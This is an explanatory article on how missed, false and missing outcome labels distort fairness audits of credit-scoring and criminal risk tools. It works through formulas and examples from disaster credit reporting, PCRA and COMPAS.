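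A disaster flag sits in a separate field from the payment status, so a 90-day label built from account data still records missed payments. The label misses them if the lender doesn't report them. Industry participants told Guttman-Kenney that some lenders do this during disasters, but nobody can count the cases from credit files. From 2018 to 2020, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-backed mortgage companies, also told servicers not to update the delinquency status of borrowers affected by a disaster. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, lenders agreed to report no negative information on mortgages for 90 days. In places with frequent disasters, such arrangements can lower recorded default even when residents miss more payments.

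### What masking costs a model

Guttman-Kenney also estimated how much worse lenders' predictions would be if credit files hid delinquencies in disaster areas. He used data on 23.3 million consumers as of October 2017, training models on 70% of them and testing on the rest. The models predicted whether a consumer would have any new 90-day delinquency in the following 24 months, as 16.9% did. He measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. When the inputs included all past delinquencies, the AUC was 0.890.

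| Past delinquencies masked | Share of all past delinquencies | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| New ones within three months of a disaster | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| New ones within twelve months of a disaster | 11.4% | 0.32% |
| The same, and still masked afterwards | 32.6% | 0.51% |
| All, with or without a disaster | 100% | 1.05% |

The three-month policy makes the model only slightly less accurate. Out of 10,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the full model ranks about 8,902 correctly and the three-month version about 8,892. A model with no delinquency history still ranks 8,809 correctly, because card use, balances and other inputs contain most of the information. Masking only delinquencies with disaster flags makes almost no difference, since they are 0.03% of the total.

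This study masks past delinquencies only in the model's inputs and leaves the outcome it has to predict intact. Guttman-Kenney chose an outcome window that ended in October 2019 so that pandemic non-reporting would not affect it. The small losses in the table are therefore not evidence that student loan labels from 2022 are reliable. When only the inputs are incomplete, the test data still contain the later defaults, so a researcher can measure how much worse the model predicts. If the outcome is missing, the test data are wrong too, and a model could score a high AUC by predicting which defaults get recorded while doing badly on the others.

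### Should a missed payment always count?

A complete record is arguably not always a more accurate guide to risk. A flood can close a borrower's workplace or cut off the post, and federal aid may arrive only after a payment is late, but the borrower may then recover fully. In Guttman-Kenney's models, disaster delinquencies generally predicted future default less strongly than other delinquencies, and including them as a separate predictor raised the AUC by only 0.08%. He also cites evidence that delinquencies in recessions can lower people's credit scores for longer than their risk justifies.

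Flagged delinquencies, however, signalled slightly higher risk than unflagged ones, probably because lenders flag a more indebted group of customers. Under the longer masking policies, people with no delinquencies to mask would also pay higher interest rates.

Borrowers who skipped student loan payments during the on-ramp may have made a sensible choice if they knew the missed payments would not be reported to the credit bureaus. More than three quarters of the recent defaulters were not past due in 2019, although nearly half had no loan or no payment due then. Their other debts suggest wider financial trouble, and their average credit score was already 567 before the student loan delinquencies appeared. The about 400,000 people who had scores above 720 but were reported 90 days late in early 2025 are harder to judge.

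The woman scored in June 2022 is a defaulter, and her file is wrong, if the true outcome is whether she paid what she owed. But if the true outcome is how she would behave when missed payments have their normal consequences, nine months without those consequences can't show it, and calling her a defaulter could be as misleading as calling her a good payer. An auditor can leave student loans out of everyone's label for those years, but the audit then covers only other debts, which this woman doesn't have.

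## How does label error distort each fairness measure?

If police miss the same share of reoffenders with high risk ratings as with low ones, re-arrest data overstate a risk tool's false positive rate and understate its positive predictive value, but give the right false negative rate. If police miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, the data can make a tool that treats the groups identically look biased, or hide a real bias. These distortions change if the chance of arrest depends on the risk rating, the data contain false entries, or some people have no recorded outcome.

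### Missed events that don't depend on the score

If a share $p^*$ of a group reoffends, police miss a share $m$ of the reoffenders, and the records contain no false entries, then the recorded base rate is $p=(1-m)\,p^*$.

If a reoffender's chance of arrest doesn't depend on the tool's rating, the reoffenders with a re-arrest are like a random sample of all reoffenders. The tool rates the same share of them low risk, so

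$$\mathrm{FNR} = \mathrm{FNR}^*.$$

Among people rated high risk, a share $\mathrm{PPV}^*$ reoffend, and police arrest $1-m$ of those:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = (1-m)\,\mathrm{PPV}^*.$$

The false positive rate takes one more step, because the people without a re-arrest are a mixture. Most did not reoffend, and the tool flags a share $\mathrm{FPR}^*$ of them. The rest are hidden reoffenders, who make up $m\,p^*$ of the whole group, and the tool flags a share $1-\mathrm{FNR}^*$ of them. Adding up the flagged people and dividing by everyone without a re-arrest gives

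$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}^*(1-p^*) + m\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}^*)\,p^*}{1-(1-m)\,p^*}.$$

This is a weighted average of $\mathrm{FPR}^*$ and $1-\mathrm{FNR}^*$. The recorded FPR is therefore too high for any tool that flags reoffenders more often than other people, because each hidden reoffender it flags counts as a false positive.

Fogliato and colleagues give equivalent formulas, along with one for the AUC, which compares people's scores in pairs. If $\rho$ is the share of hidden reoffenders among people without a re-arrest, then

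$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{AUC}^* + \rho/2.$$

Reoffenders who are not re-arrested have the same distribution of scores as those who are, so in a pair with one of each, the re-arrested person has the higher score half the time. Including these pairs pulls the AUC towards one half.

### An even-handed tool that fails an audit

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 350 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B.

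In group A, 400 people have a new arrest, and the tool flagged 280 of them. It also flagged 220 of the 600 people without one, of whom 150 did not reoffend and 70 were hidden reoffenders. In group B, 250 people have a new arrest, and the tool flagged 175 of them. It also flagged 325 of the 750 people without one, and more than half of those 325 were hidden reoffenders.

| | True value, both groups | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
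|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 56% | 35% |

Group B's reoffenders are less likely to be in the arrest data, and this difference in policing alone would lead an auditor to conclude that the tool is biased against group B. The tool would seem to flag more of that group's people who don't reoffend, and to be wrong about most of those it flags. The missing arrests also make the tool seem worse at ranking people by risk. If its underlying score had a true AUC of 0.75 in both groups, the recorded AUC would be 0.71 in group A and 0.67 in group B.

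No test on these data alone could reveal the mistake, because the table for group B would look the same if police had caught every reoffender, only 250 people had reoffended, and the tool had flagged 325 of the other 750. If the agency responded by raising the cutoff for group B, it would create a real disparity, because the tool would then miss more than 30% of that group's reoffenders.

### A biased tool that passes

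Calibration can fail in the opposite way. With the same kind of error, the re-arrest rate at any score $s$ is

$$P(Y=1 \mid s, a) = (1-m_a)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid s, a).$$

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people with a certain score are re-arrested in both group A and group B. A calibration audit would find no difference between the groups. But if police catch 80% of reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B, then 50 of every 100 people with that score reoffended in group A and 80 in group B. A judge who treats everyone with this score alike accepts a 50% risk of a new offence from people in group A and an 80% risk from people in group B.

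If a tool's score meant a 50% chance of reoffending in both groups, the re-arrest rates at that score would be 40% in group A and 25% in group B. The tool would fail the audit, and an auditor would say that it exaggerated group B's risk.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that if the label depends on group membership even among people with the same true outcome, a model that passes the calibration test on the label will usually fail it on the true outcome. The exception is when the errors cancel out among people with the same score. For example, police might catch fewer of group B's robberies but more of its drug offences, in proportions that balance at every score.

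If the label depends on the true outcome but not otherwise on the group, failing the test on the label implies failing it on the true outcome. Passing on the label is weaker evidence, because a noisy label can hide a real difference.

Mhasawade and colleagues' main example is a 2019 audit by Ziad Obermeyer and others of a health care model that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The model predicted costs well for black and white patients. But black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on them for the same level of need.

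### When high scorers are more likely to be caught

Everything so far assumes that police catch high-rated and low-rated reoffenders equally often. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, show that this assumption determines the true false negative rate exactly and narrows the possible range of the other measures. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can give "a false sense of security".

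The chance that an offence leads to arrest could easily depend on the person's risk score. A high score may lead to closer supervision, which makes it more likely that someone notices a new offence. High scores also often reflect past arrests, which are more common where there are more police. On the other hand, some frequent offenders are good at avoiding arrest.

The next table uses the same 500 reoffenders in group A, of whom the tool flags 350. Police arrest 400 of the 500 in every row except the first, but the mix of high-rated and low-rated people among those arrested changes.

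| Whom police arrest | Flagged reoffenders arrested | Unflagged reoffenders arrested | FNR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reoffender | 350 | 150 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Both kinds equally often | 280 | 120 | 30% | 36.7% | 56% |
| More of the flagged | 315 | 85 | 21.3% | 30.8% | 63% |
| Fewer of the flagged | 260 | 140 | 35% | 40% | 52% |

If police watch high scorers more closely, the tool appears to miss 21% of reoffenders when it actually misses 30%. It can also look more accurate overall than it is. For a tool with only two ratings, the AUC is the average of $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ and $1-\mathrm{FPR}$. The true AUC is 0.70, but the third row gives 0.74.

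Equal re-arrest rates therefore do not guarantee a sound comparison. If police watched high scorers closely in one group but not in the other, both groups could have a re-arrest rate of 40% and the audit would still show a gap of about nine points in the false negative rate.

Two rules from Fogliato and colleagues give the direction of the error when there are no false entries. The recorded FNR is too low if the tool misses hidden reoffenders more often than reoffenders with a re-arrest. The recorded FPR is too high if the tool flags hidden reoffenders more often than people without a re-arrest overall. Therefore, if a tool flags people with a re-arrest more often than people without one, its recorded FNR can't be too high while its recorded FPR is too low. The recorded PPV can never be too high, because finding a hidden reoffender among the people flagged can only turn an apparent mistake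 into a correct prediction.

Fogliato and colleagues think a tool is unlikely to be better at flagging hidden reoffenders, who escape arrest, than arrested ones, so false negative rates calculated from arrest records are probably too low. This fits the simple model in which people who offend rarely are the most likely to escape arrest, provided that they also get lower scores. In simulations where the chance of arrest rose or fell steadily with risk, hidden reoffenders were spread across the scores and always fell on both sides of the cutoff. Researchers can also calculate limits for each measure without assuming anything about which reoffenders the police miss, but these limits are wide.

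### How the score picks up the error

Training a model on arrests can itself create a link between the score and the label error. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) shows for linear regression that when label error is correlated with a predictor, the model's errors in predicting the true outcome are generally correlated with that predictor too. The paper uses an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel in which the predictors are a person's past arrests and how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood.

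Suppose two men each had two arrests last year. The first lives where police make an arrest for one offence in five, so he probably committed about ten offences. The second lives where they make an arrest for one in ten, so he probably committed about twenty. If each man's number of offences moves halfway back towards an average of ten next year, the first will commit ten again and can expect two arrests, while the second will commit fifteen and can expect one and a half.

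If two men have the same arrest history, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood is likely to be arrested more in future but has probably offended less in the past. A model that uses neighbourhood will therefore correctly rank him higher for arrests but wrongly rank him higher for crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote the same example, in which leaving out neighbourhood gives better predictions of crime. This doesn't hold if neighbourhood is also strongly related to offending itself.

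The test data may contain the same error, which would mislead an auditor. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model worse at predicting crime but better at predicting arrests, so the audit would show an improvement.

### Adding false entries

Let a share $f$ of people without the true outcome have a false entry, again regardless of their score. The formulas become

$$\mathrm{PPV} = (1-m)\,\mathrm{PPV}^* + f\,(1-\mathrm{PPV}^*),$$

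$$\mathrm{FNR} = \frac{(1-m)\,p^*\,\mathrm{FNR}^* + f\,(1-p^*)(1-\mathrm{FPR}^*)}{p},$$

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{(1-f)(1-p^*)\,\mathrm{FPR}^* + m\,p^*\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}^*)}{1-p},$$

where $p=(1-m)\,p^*+f\,(1-p^*)$ as before. If there are false entries but no missed events, the FPR is correct, and the FNR and PPV are both too high for any tool that does better than chance.

A few wrongful arrests make little difference in group A. If police arrest 20 of the 500 people who did not reoffend, the recorded FNR rises from 30% to 31.9%, and the PPV from 56% to 57.2%. Which 20 people are arrested matters more. If they all have high-risk ratings, perhaps because they live in a heavily patrolled area, their wrongful arrests count as correct predictions, so the FNR falls to 28.6% and the PPV rises to 60%.

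The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the base rate while still distorting the error rates. If police missed 20% of reoffenders and wrongly arrested 20% of non-reoffenders, group A's re-arrest rate would still match its true reoffending rate of 50%, but its recorded FNR and FPR would both be 38% instead of 30%. An auditor who checked only that the re-arrest rate matched a reliable estimate of reoffending would miss this distortion.

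In credit data, where default is rare, falsely recorded defaults mostly distort the false negative rate. In the earlier example, 5% of 10,000 borrowers really default, and the files miss 10% of those defaults and wrongly record a default for 1% of the other borrowers. Suppose a model flags 70% of the true defaulters and 20% of the rest.

| | True value | 1% false entries | 2% false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
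| False negative rate | 30% | 38.7% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.6% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

Most people with a false default entry resemble good payers, so the model rates them low risk and the audit counts each one as a defaulter the model missed. If mixed files were twice as common in one group, the model's false negative rate would appear six percentage points higher for that group, but its false positive rate would show almost no difference.

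Fawkes and colleagues compared how fragile the measures are by training models on 14 standard datasets and calculating the worst distortion that a given amount of label error could cause. Equality of predictive value was the most fragile, and equality of FPR or FNR was less fragile. Demographic parity, which requires that the tool flag the same share of each group, was the most robust. Because demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, label error can't affect it in an audit, but the measure also can't show whether the flags are right.

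### People with no outcome at all

A defendant in jail can't be arrested on the street, and a rejected loan applicant has no loan to repay, so their labels are missing rather than wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because judges' and lenders' decisions determine who has a label. Recording a detained defendant as "no new arrest" replaces a missing label with one that may be wrong.

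Neither label error nor underrepresentation is always worse than the other, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that corrupting a disadvantaged group's labels reduced the trained models' fairness much more than shrinking the group's share of the training data. Even when the corruption was fairly weak, leaving the group out of training altogether gave better results than including it with bad labels.

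Missing labels can make an audit meaningless. Suppose a lender wants to know whether it approves the same share of good payers in each group, but it can identify good payers only among the people it approved. It will find that it approved 100% of good payers in both groups, however it made its decisions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They also prove more broadly that equality between groups among accepted people does not imply equality among all applicants, even for measures that are less obviously circular.

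The lender could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but this creates another bias. Suppose it rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and its model overstates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both. The estimated repayment rate is then 6 points too high for the first group and 2 points too high for the second. In Valdrighi and colleagues' formula, the bias in each group is the prediction error multiplied by the rejection rate, so equal prediction errors can still distort the comparison between groups when their rejection rates differ.

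### Residual unfairness

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) show that a model made fair on people with known outcomes can remain unfair when it is used on everyone. They also show that this "residual unfairness" can harm the same group that past decisions harmed.

A hypothetical lender has 500 good payers among the applicants in each of two groups. It approved 400 of them in group 1, including many with mediocre scores, but only 200 in group 2, nearly all with excellent scores. A developer now sets a separate score cutoff for each group so that 90% of its previously approved good payers pass.

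| Good payers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Previously approved | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, pass the new cutoff | 360 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Previously rejected | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, pass the new cutoff | 30 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| All who pass | 390 (78%) | 270 (54%) |

The model passes the fairness test on the lender's data, yet it rejects 22% of the good payers in group 1 and 46% in group 2. Kallus and Zhou attribute this gap to the lender giving the two groups unequal "benefit of the doubt". The lender gave group 2 little, so the group 2 members it approved are an unusually strong sample, and a cutoff based on them is too strict for the rest of the group.

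Their simulated example has 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with fewer bank accounts and more past delinquencies. Every equal-opportunity policy fitted to the approved loans was stricter on that group than the matching policy fitted to all applicants. The scores were accurate for both approved and rejected applicants, so the harm came entirely from adjusting the cutoffs on approved applicants only.

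Kallus and Zhou also examined New York's stop-and-frisk records, which show whether police found a weapon on the people they stopped but don't cover anyone else. They trained a model to decide whom to search and adjusted it so that it wrongly selected 11% of unarmed people in every racial group in the police data. They estimated that in the city's population, the figure would still be 11% for white non-Hispanic people, but 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

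Kallus and Zhou produced the estimates for the city by reweighting the people police stopped, by race and precinct. If police stop one in ten people of a given race in a precinct, each person they stop counts as ten. This method assumes that people of the same race in the same precinct are otherwise similar whether or not police stopped them. That is a strong assumption, because police presumably choose whom to stop partly by how people behave, so the exact percentages are less convincing than the direction of the result.

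Reweighting requires the decision to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features. This condition fails for bail if judges respond to something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. It can also fail for loans if the best applicants take offers from other lenders. If a lender rejected everyone with a certain profile, there are no repayment records for that profile to reweight.

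*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting with a model of the missing outcomes, a standard way to guard against either one being wrong. The method still requires the decision to depend only on recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) drops that requirement and gives a range of possible answers instead of a single number. An auditor then has to consider every plausible set of missing outcomes and use each one to judge both the model and the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

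### Wrong and missing labels together

Correcting for missing labels does not fix wrong ones. A researcher can reweight released defendants to resemble all defendants and still count undetected reoffenders as successes. The two problems can also compound. Fawkes and colleagues examined a model that had equal error rates across groups on the Adult dataset, a benchmark from US census records. They calculated how large the true disparity could be if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing. In the worst case, it could be as large as the measure allows. This is an upper bound, not a forecast, but it assumes far less error than there is in re-arrest data.

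In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) correct for both problems, and for the fact that a decision can change the true outcome and the label's error rates. They reanalysed the data behind the health-cost audit, treating high cost as a label for high medical need. Among patients outside a special care programme, 37% of those without high need had high costs, and 39% of those with high need did not. Among patients in the programme, these figures were 64% and 13%, probably because closer medical attention costs money. Close supervision after release from jail could plausibly have a similar effect on arrests.

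Guerdan and colleagues therefore allow separate error rates $m_t$ and $f_t$ for each decision $t$, such as release with or without supervision. For a person with features $x$,

$$P(Y_t=1 \mid x) = (1-m_t)\,P(Y_t^*=1 \mid x) + f_t\,\bigl(1-P(Y_t^*=1 \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $Y_t$ and $Y_t^*$ are the label and the true outcome that would follow decision $t$. Their method changes how much each label counts in training, so that the average penalty matches the one that the true outcomes would give.

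In group B, for example, where $m=0.5$ and there are no false entries, each re-arrest adds two reoffenders and subtracts one non-reoffender. The correction therefore turns 250 re-arrests and 750 people without one into 500 reoffenders and 500 others. Among the flagged people, it turns 175 re-arrests and 325 others into 350 reoffenders and 150 others, which are the true numbers. Guerdan and colleagues then reweight people by how likely they were to receive the decision they got, which corrects for the selection.

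The method was tested on simulated data, where the true outcomes are known. In the case closest to re-arrest, the labels missed 40% of events under the decision of interest and contained no false entries.

| Training method | Accuracy on the true outcome |
|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2% |
| Allows for the decision, but not label error | 51.4% |
| True outcomes, but ignores the decision | 61.6% |
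| Corrects for label error and selection, error rates known | 73.7% |
| Corrects for label error and selection, error rates estimated | 69.1% |
| True outcomes under the decision of interest | 77.1% |

Correcting for the decision alone was worse than doing nothing here. But it did very well, at 75.1%, when missed events and false entries were equally common, because equal error rates leave the best cutoff unchanged. In tests based on real health and employment data with added label error, reweighting brought no clear benefit beyond correcting for label error.

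The method also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who receives a given decision. If error rates differed by race, the method would have to be combined with other techniques. The hardest part is finding $m_t$ and $f_t$. One option is to assume that some people are certain to have the true outcome, in which case the highest predicted label rate equals $1-m_t$. This assumption did not hold in either real dataset and led to poor results.

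The assumption that the riskiest people are certain to have the outcome would probably fail for reoffending too. Suppose the riskiest defendants have an 85% chance of reoffending and police catch 80% of reoffenders. The highest re-arrest rate is then 68%, and a researcher who assumed these defendants were certain to reoffend would estimate that police miss 32% of reoffenders instead of 20%. The method worked well when Guerdan and colleagues combined a known base rate with the assumption that some people have no risk, but arrest data can't supply the true base rate of reoffending.

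## How far do audits of criminal risk tools change once unrecorded offending is allowed for?

A few unrecorded reoffenders can reverse an audit's finding on calibration. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS is much less sensitive to such omissions, and would remain even if black and white defendants reoffended equally often. Nobody knows how many reoffenders the police miss in each group, so researchers have either calculated how much an audit's results could change or used surveys to simulate the missing offences.

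### A standard audit

*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts office that developed the tool. The PCRA scores people from 0 to 18 using 15 items on criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social ties and attitudes. Criminal history accounts for up to 9 of the 18 points.

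Skeem and Lowenkamp took people assessed between 2010 and 2013 and paired each black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, which left 33,074 people. They searched national records for new arrests over at least one year, and nearly three years on average. They counted arrests for anything except technical violations, and separately counted arrests for violence, which they preferred as the less biased label.

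| PCRA risk band | Any arrest, black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low to moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

To test calibration, Skeem and Lowenkamp predicted arrest from the PCRA score alone and then checked whether adding race improved the prediction. It made no significant difference when the outcome was any arrest, but helped slightly when the outcome was violent arrest. White people had somewhat fewer violent arrests than black people with the same score, so the PCRA slightly overestimated their risk. Without the matching, it overestimated white people's risk for both outcomes. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that there was little evidence of bias.

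They also asked whether biased arrest records were simply predicting biased arrests, and answered no. Criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races, the PCRA's other items improved the prediction further, and similar tools have predicted offences that people reported themselves. This is good reason to think that the PCRA predicts more than police behaviour, but it doesn't show that a given score means the same chance of *offending* in both groups.

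In the moderate band, 16% of black people and 14% of white people had a violent arrest. The tool could be calibrated or miscalibrated given these same arrest rates, depending on what share of violent reoffenders police caught in each group. If police caught 57% of the black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones, 28% of each group reoffended and the tool is calibrated. If police caught 40% of the black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones, the true rates are 40% and 28%, and the tool badly understates black people's risk relative to white people's.

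Skeem and Lowenkamp repeated the analysis with a model that allowed for differences between jurisdictions and got similar results. This gives some protection against the pooling problem seen in Memphis and Nashville, although one jurisdiction can contain several police forces.

### Moving people between the cells

In 2020, Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many reoffenders would have to go unrecorded to change an audit's conclusion, rather than assuming an arrest rate.

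They start from the usual table of labels and ratings. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of a group with label $i$ and rating $j$, so $p_{01}$ is the share with no re-arrest and a high-risk rating. Let $\alpha_0$ be the share of the group who are hidden reoffenders with a low rating, and $\alpha_1$ the share who are hidden reoffenders with a high rating. Moving these people to the row where they belong gives the true table:

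| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | $p_{00}-\alpha_0$ | $p_{01}-\alpha_1$ |
| Reoffended | $p_{10}+\alpha_0$ | $p_{11}+\alpha_1$ |

Write $\alpha=\alpha_0+\alpha_1$ for all the hidden reoffenders. The true error measures follow directly:

$$\mathrm{FPR}^*=\frac{p_{01}-\alpha_1}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha},\qquad \mathrm{FNR}^*=\frac{p_{10}+\alpha_0}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha},\qquad \mathrm{PPV}^*=\frac{p_{11}+\alpha_1}{p_{01}+p_{11}}.$$

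An auditor can try different values of $\alpha$ but doesn't know how the hidden reoffenders split between low and high ratings. The extreme cases put all of them on one side, which gives these limits:

$$\frac{p_{01}-\alpha}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha}\le \mathrm{FPR}^*\le\frac{p_{01}}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha},$$

$$\frac{p_{10}}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha}\le \mathrm{FNR}^*\le\frac{p_{10}+\alpha}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha},$$

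$$\mathrm{PPV}\le \mathrm{PPV}^*\le\frac{p_{11}+\alpha}{p_{01}+p_{11}}.$$

(The lower limit for the FPR and the upper limit for the PPV need at least $\alpha$ of the group to have a high rating and no re-arrest, since otherwise the hidden reoffenders wouldn't all fit in that cell.)

The missed-event rate $m$ is a share of reoffenders, while $\alpha$ is a share of the whole group. If 40% of a group are re-arrested and another 10% reoffend without being re-arrested, $\alpha$ is 10% but $m$ is 10/50, or 20%.

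Besides ruling out false arrests, Fogliato and colleagues assume in the main paper that the data for black defendants contain no errors, so only white defendants can be hidden reoffenders. They call this assumption implausible too, and suggest reading $\alpha$ as the *extra* hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with black defendants.

### COMPAS if both groups reoffend equally

Chouldechova's incompatibility result depends on unequal base rates, so some people concluded that COMPAS's unequal error rates were a by-product of unequal re-arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by supposing that black and white defendants truly reoffended at the same rate. Re-arrest rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so 12% of white defendants (about 295 of 2,454) would have to have reoffended without being re-arrested. Police would then have missed 23% of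 white reoffenders.

ProPublica's counts and the formulas above give the following results for white defendants, with the recorded figures for black defendants in the last row:

| Ratings of the 295 hidden reoffenders | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden reoffenders (recorded figures) | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All low | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 195 low, 100 high | 21% | 52% | 71% |
| All high | 5% | 37% | 94% |
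| *Black defendants, recorded* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

Black defendants have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate in every row. At least one of these two gaps is also wider than in the recorded data, whatever share of the 295 people had high ratings. The gap in false positive rates widens if that share is above 23%, the gap in false negative rates widens if it is below 52%, and both widen if it is between 23% and 52%.

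There is a simple reason why equal reoffending would not rescue COMPAS. The share of a group that a tool flags is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1)=p^*(1-\mathrm{FNR}^*)+(1-p^*)\,\mathrm{FPR}^*.$$

If two groups reoffend at the same rate, and a tool has the same false positive and false negative rates for both, it must flag the same share of each group. COMPAS rated 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants high risk. So if these two groups reoffend equally often, COMPAS can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each.

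Predictive value, which Northpointe relied on to defend COMPAS, is much less stable. In the recorded data, high ratings were slightly more accurate for black defendants than for white defendants, at 63% against 59%. If just 33 of the 295 hidden reoffenders had high ratings, the order would reverse.

These calculations use ProPublica's file with its cutoff error. In the corrected file, the re-arrest rates are about 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, so equal reoffending rates would require roughly 13% of white defendants to have reoffended without being re-arrested. Because the corrected re-arrest rates are lower, police would have to miss about 30% of white reoffenders instead of 23%, which makes equal reoffending rates somewhat harder to believe.

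Fogliato and colleagues also tried other models on the COMPAS data, setting each to flag about 30% of people. For an ordinary logistic regression, and for COMPAS with a higher cutoff, hidden reoffenders could not make the error rates equal, however they were arranged, even if they made up 20% of white defendants. For two methods designed to make error rates more equal, equality became possible once $\alpha$ passed 8%. At 12%, one of these methods came close to equal error rates if a third of the hidden reoffenders had high ratings. Here, adjusting a model to be fairer on faulty labels probably also made it fairer on the true outcome.

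### What if police miss more black reoffenders?

It is reasonable to assume that more white than black reoffenders escape arrest for drug offences, but police files in many places suggest the opposite for robbery and assault. If 12% of black defendants (444 people) were hidden reoffenders and no white defendants were, the same formulas would put the black false positive rate between 27% and 60% and the false negative rate between 23% and 42%. The recorded white rates are 23% and 48%, so even under the most favourable split, black defendants would have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate, as ProPublica reported.

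In their supplement, Fogliato and colleagues show that if both groups have hidden reoffenders, the limits still hold for each group separately, but the size or direction of a gap depends on assumptions about both. If 12% of each group are hidden reoffenders, the false positive rates could be equal at 28%, but only if nearly all the hidden black reoffenders had high ratings and nearly all the hidden white ones had low ratings. The false negative rates would then be 23% for the black group and 59% for the white group, a far bigger gap than before.

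The assumption of no false arrests matters less here. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the COMPAS limits with a general-purpose solver, then tried the opposite assumption, that the data contain false entries but no missed events. They think this assumption is less realistic for COMPAS, and it gives different limits. If 5% of white defendants had a false entry and police missed nobody, the white false positive rate would be between 22% and 29% and the false negative rate between 40% and 55%. The gaps between white and black defendants would again have the same direction.

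### Twenty people at one score

The ranking and calibration results are far more sensitive to unrecorded offending. The AUC of COMPAS is about 0.69 for both races, which its developers cited as evidence of fairness. If 5% of white defendants are hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, the range is 0.51 to 0.84, from nearly useless to very good. The AUC is lowest if the hidden reoffenders are the lowest-scoring people without a re-arrest, and highest if they are the highest-scoring. If police miss reoffenders regardless of score, the formula in the previous section gives an AUC of 0.74.

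Fogliato and colleagues tested calibration in two ways. The first was the kind of regression that Skeem and Lowenkamp used, in which a significant coefficient on race means that the same score predicts different outcomes for different races. COMPAS passes this test when reoffending is measured by re-arrest. It could fail if 4% of white defendants, about 100 people, had particular scores and reoffended without being re-arrested. If the share were 7%, about 170 people, it might fail whatever their scores.

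The other test, chi-squared, compares the two races at each of the ten scores and adds up the differences. COMPAS passed this one comfortably too, with a p-value of 0.49. But 20 hidden white reoffenders would make it fail if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races was already largest. Fogliato and colleagues then limited the hidden reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the number of re-arrested white defendants with that score. With this limit, it would take 30 hidden reoffenders to make COMPAS fail, 12 with a score of 6 and 9 each at 7 and 8.

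Thirty people are 1.2% of the white defendants, and police almost certainly miss more reoffenders than that. However, a computer search chose their scores to change the audit's result as much as possible. Fogliato and colleagues accept that their worst cases are probably too pessimistic, since hidden reoffenders are likely to have a wide spread of scores. Also, the 20 people change the result of a significance test. A p-value of 0.49 meant only that the data couldn't show the score was miscalibrated, not that it was perfectly calibrated.

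A further test in the supplement is more favourable to COMPAS. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the missed-event rate for each race, assuming that it didn't depend on the score and that the riskiest people were certain to reoffend. One model gave estimates of 13% for white defendants and 7% for black defendants. At a score where half of each group had a new arrest, the true reoffending rates would then be 57% and 54%. COMPAS still passed when the researchers reweighted the data to allow for these rates.

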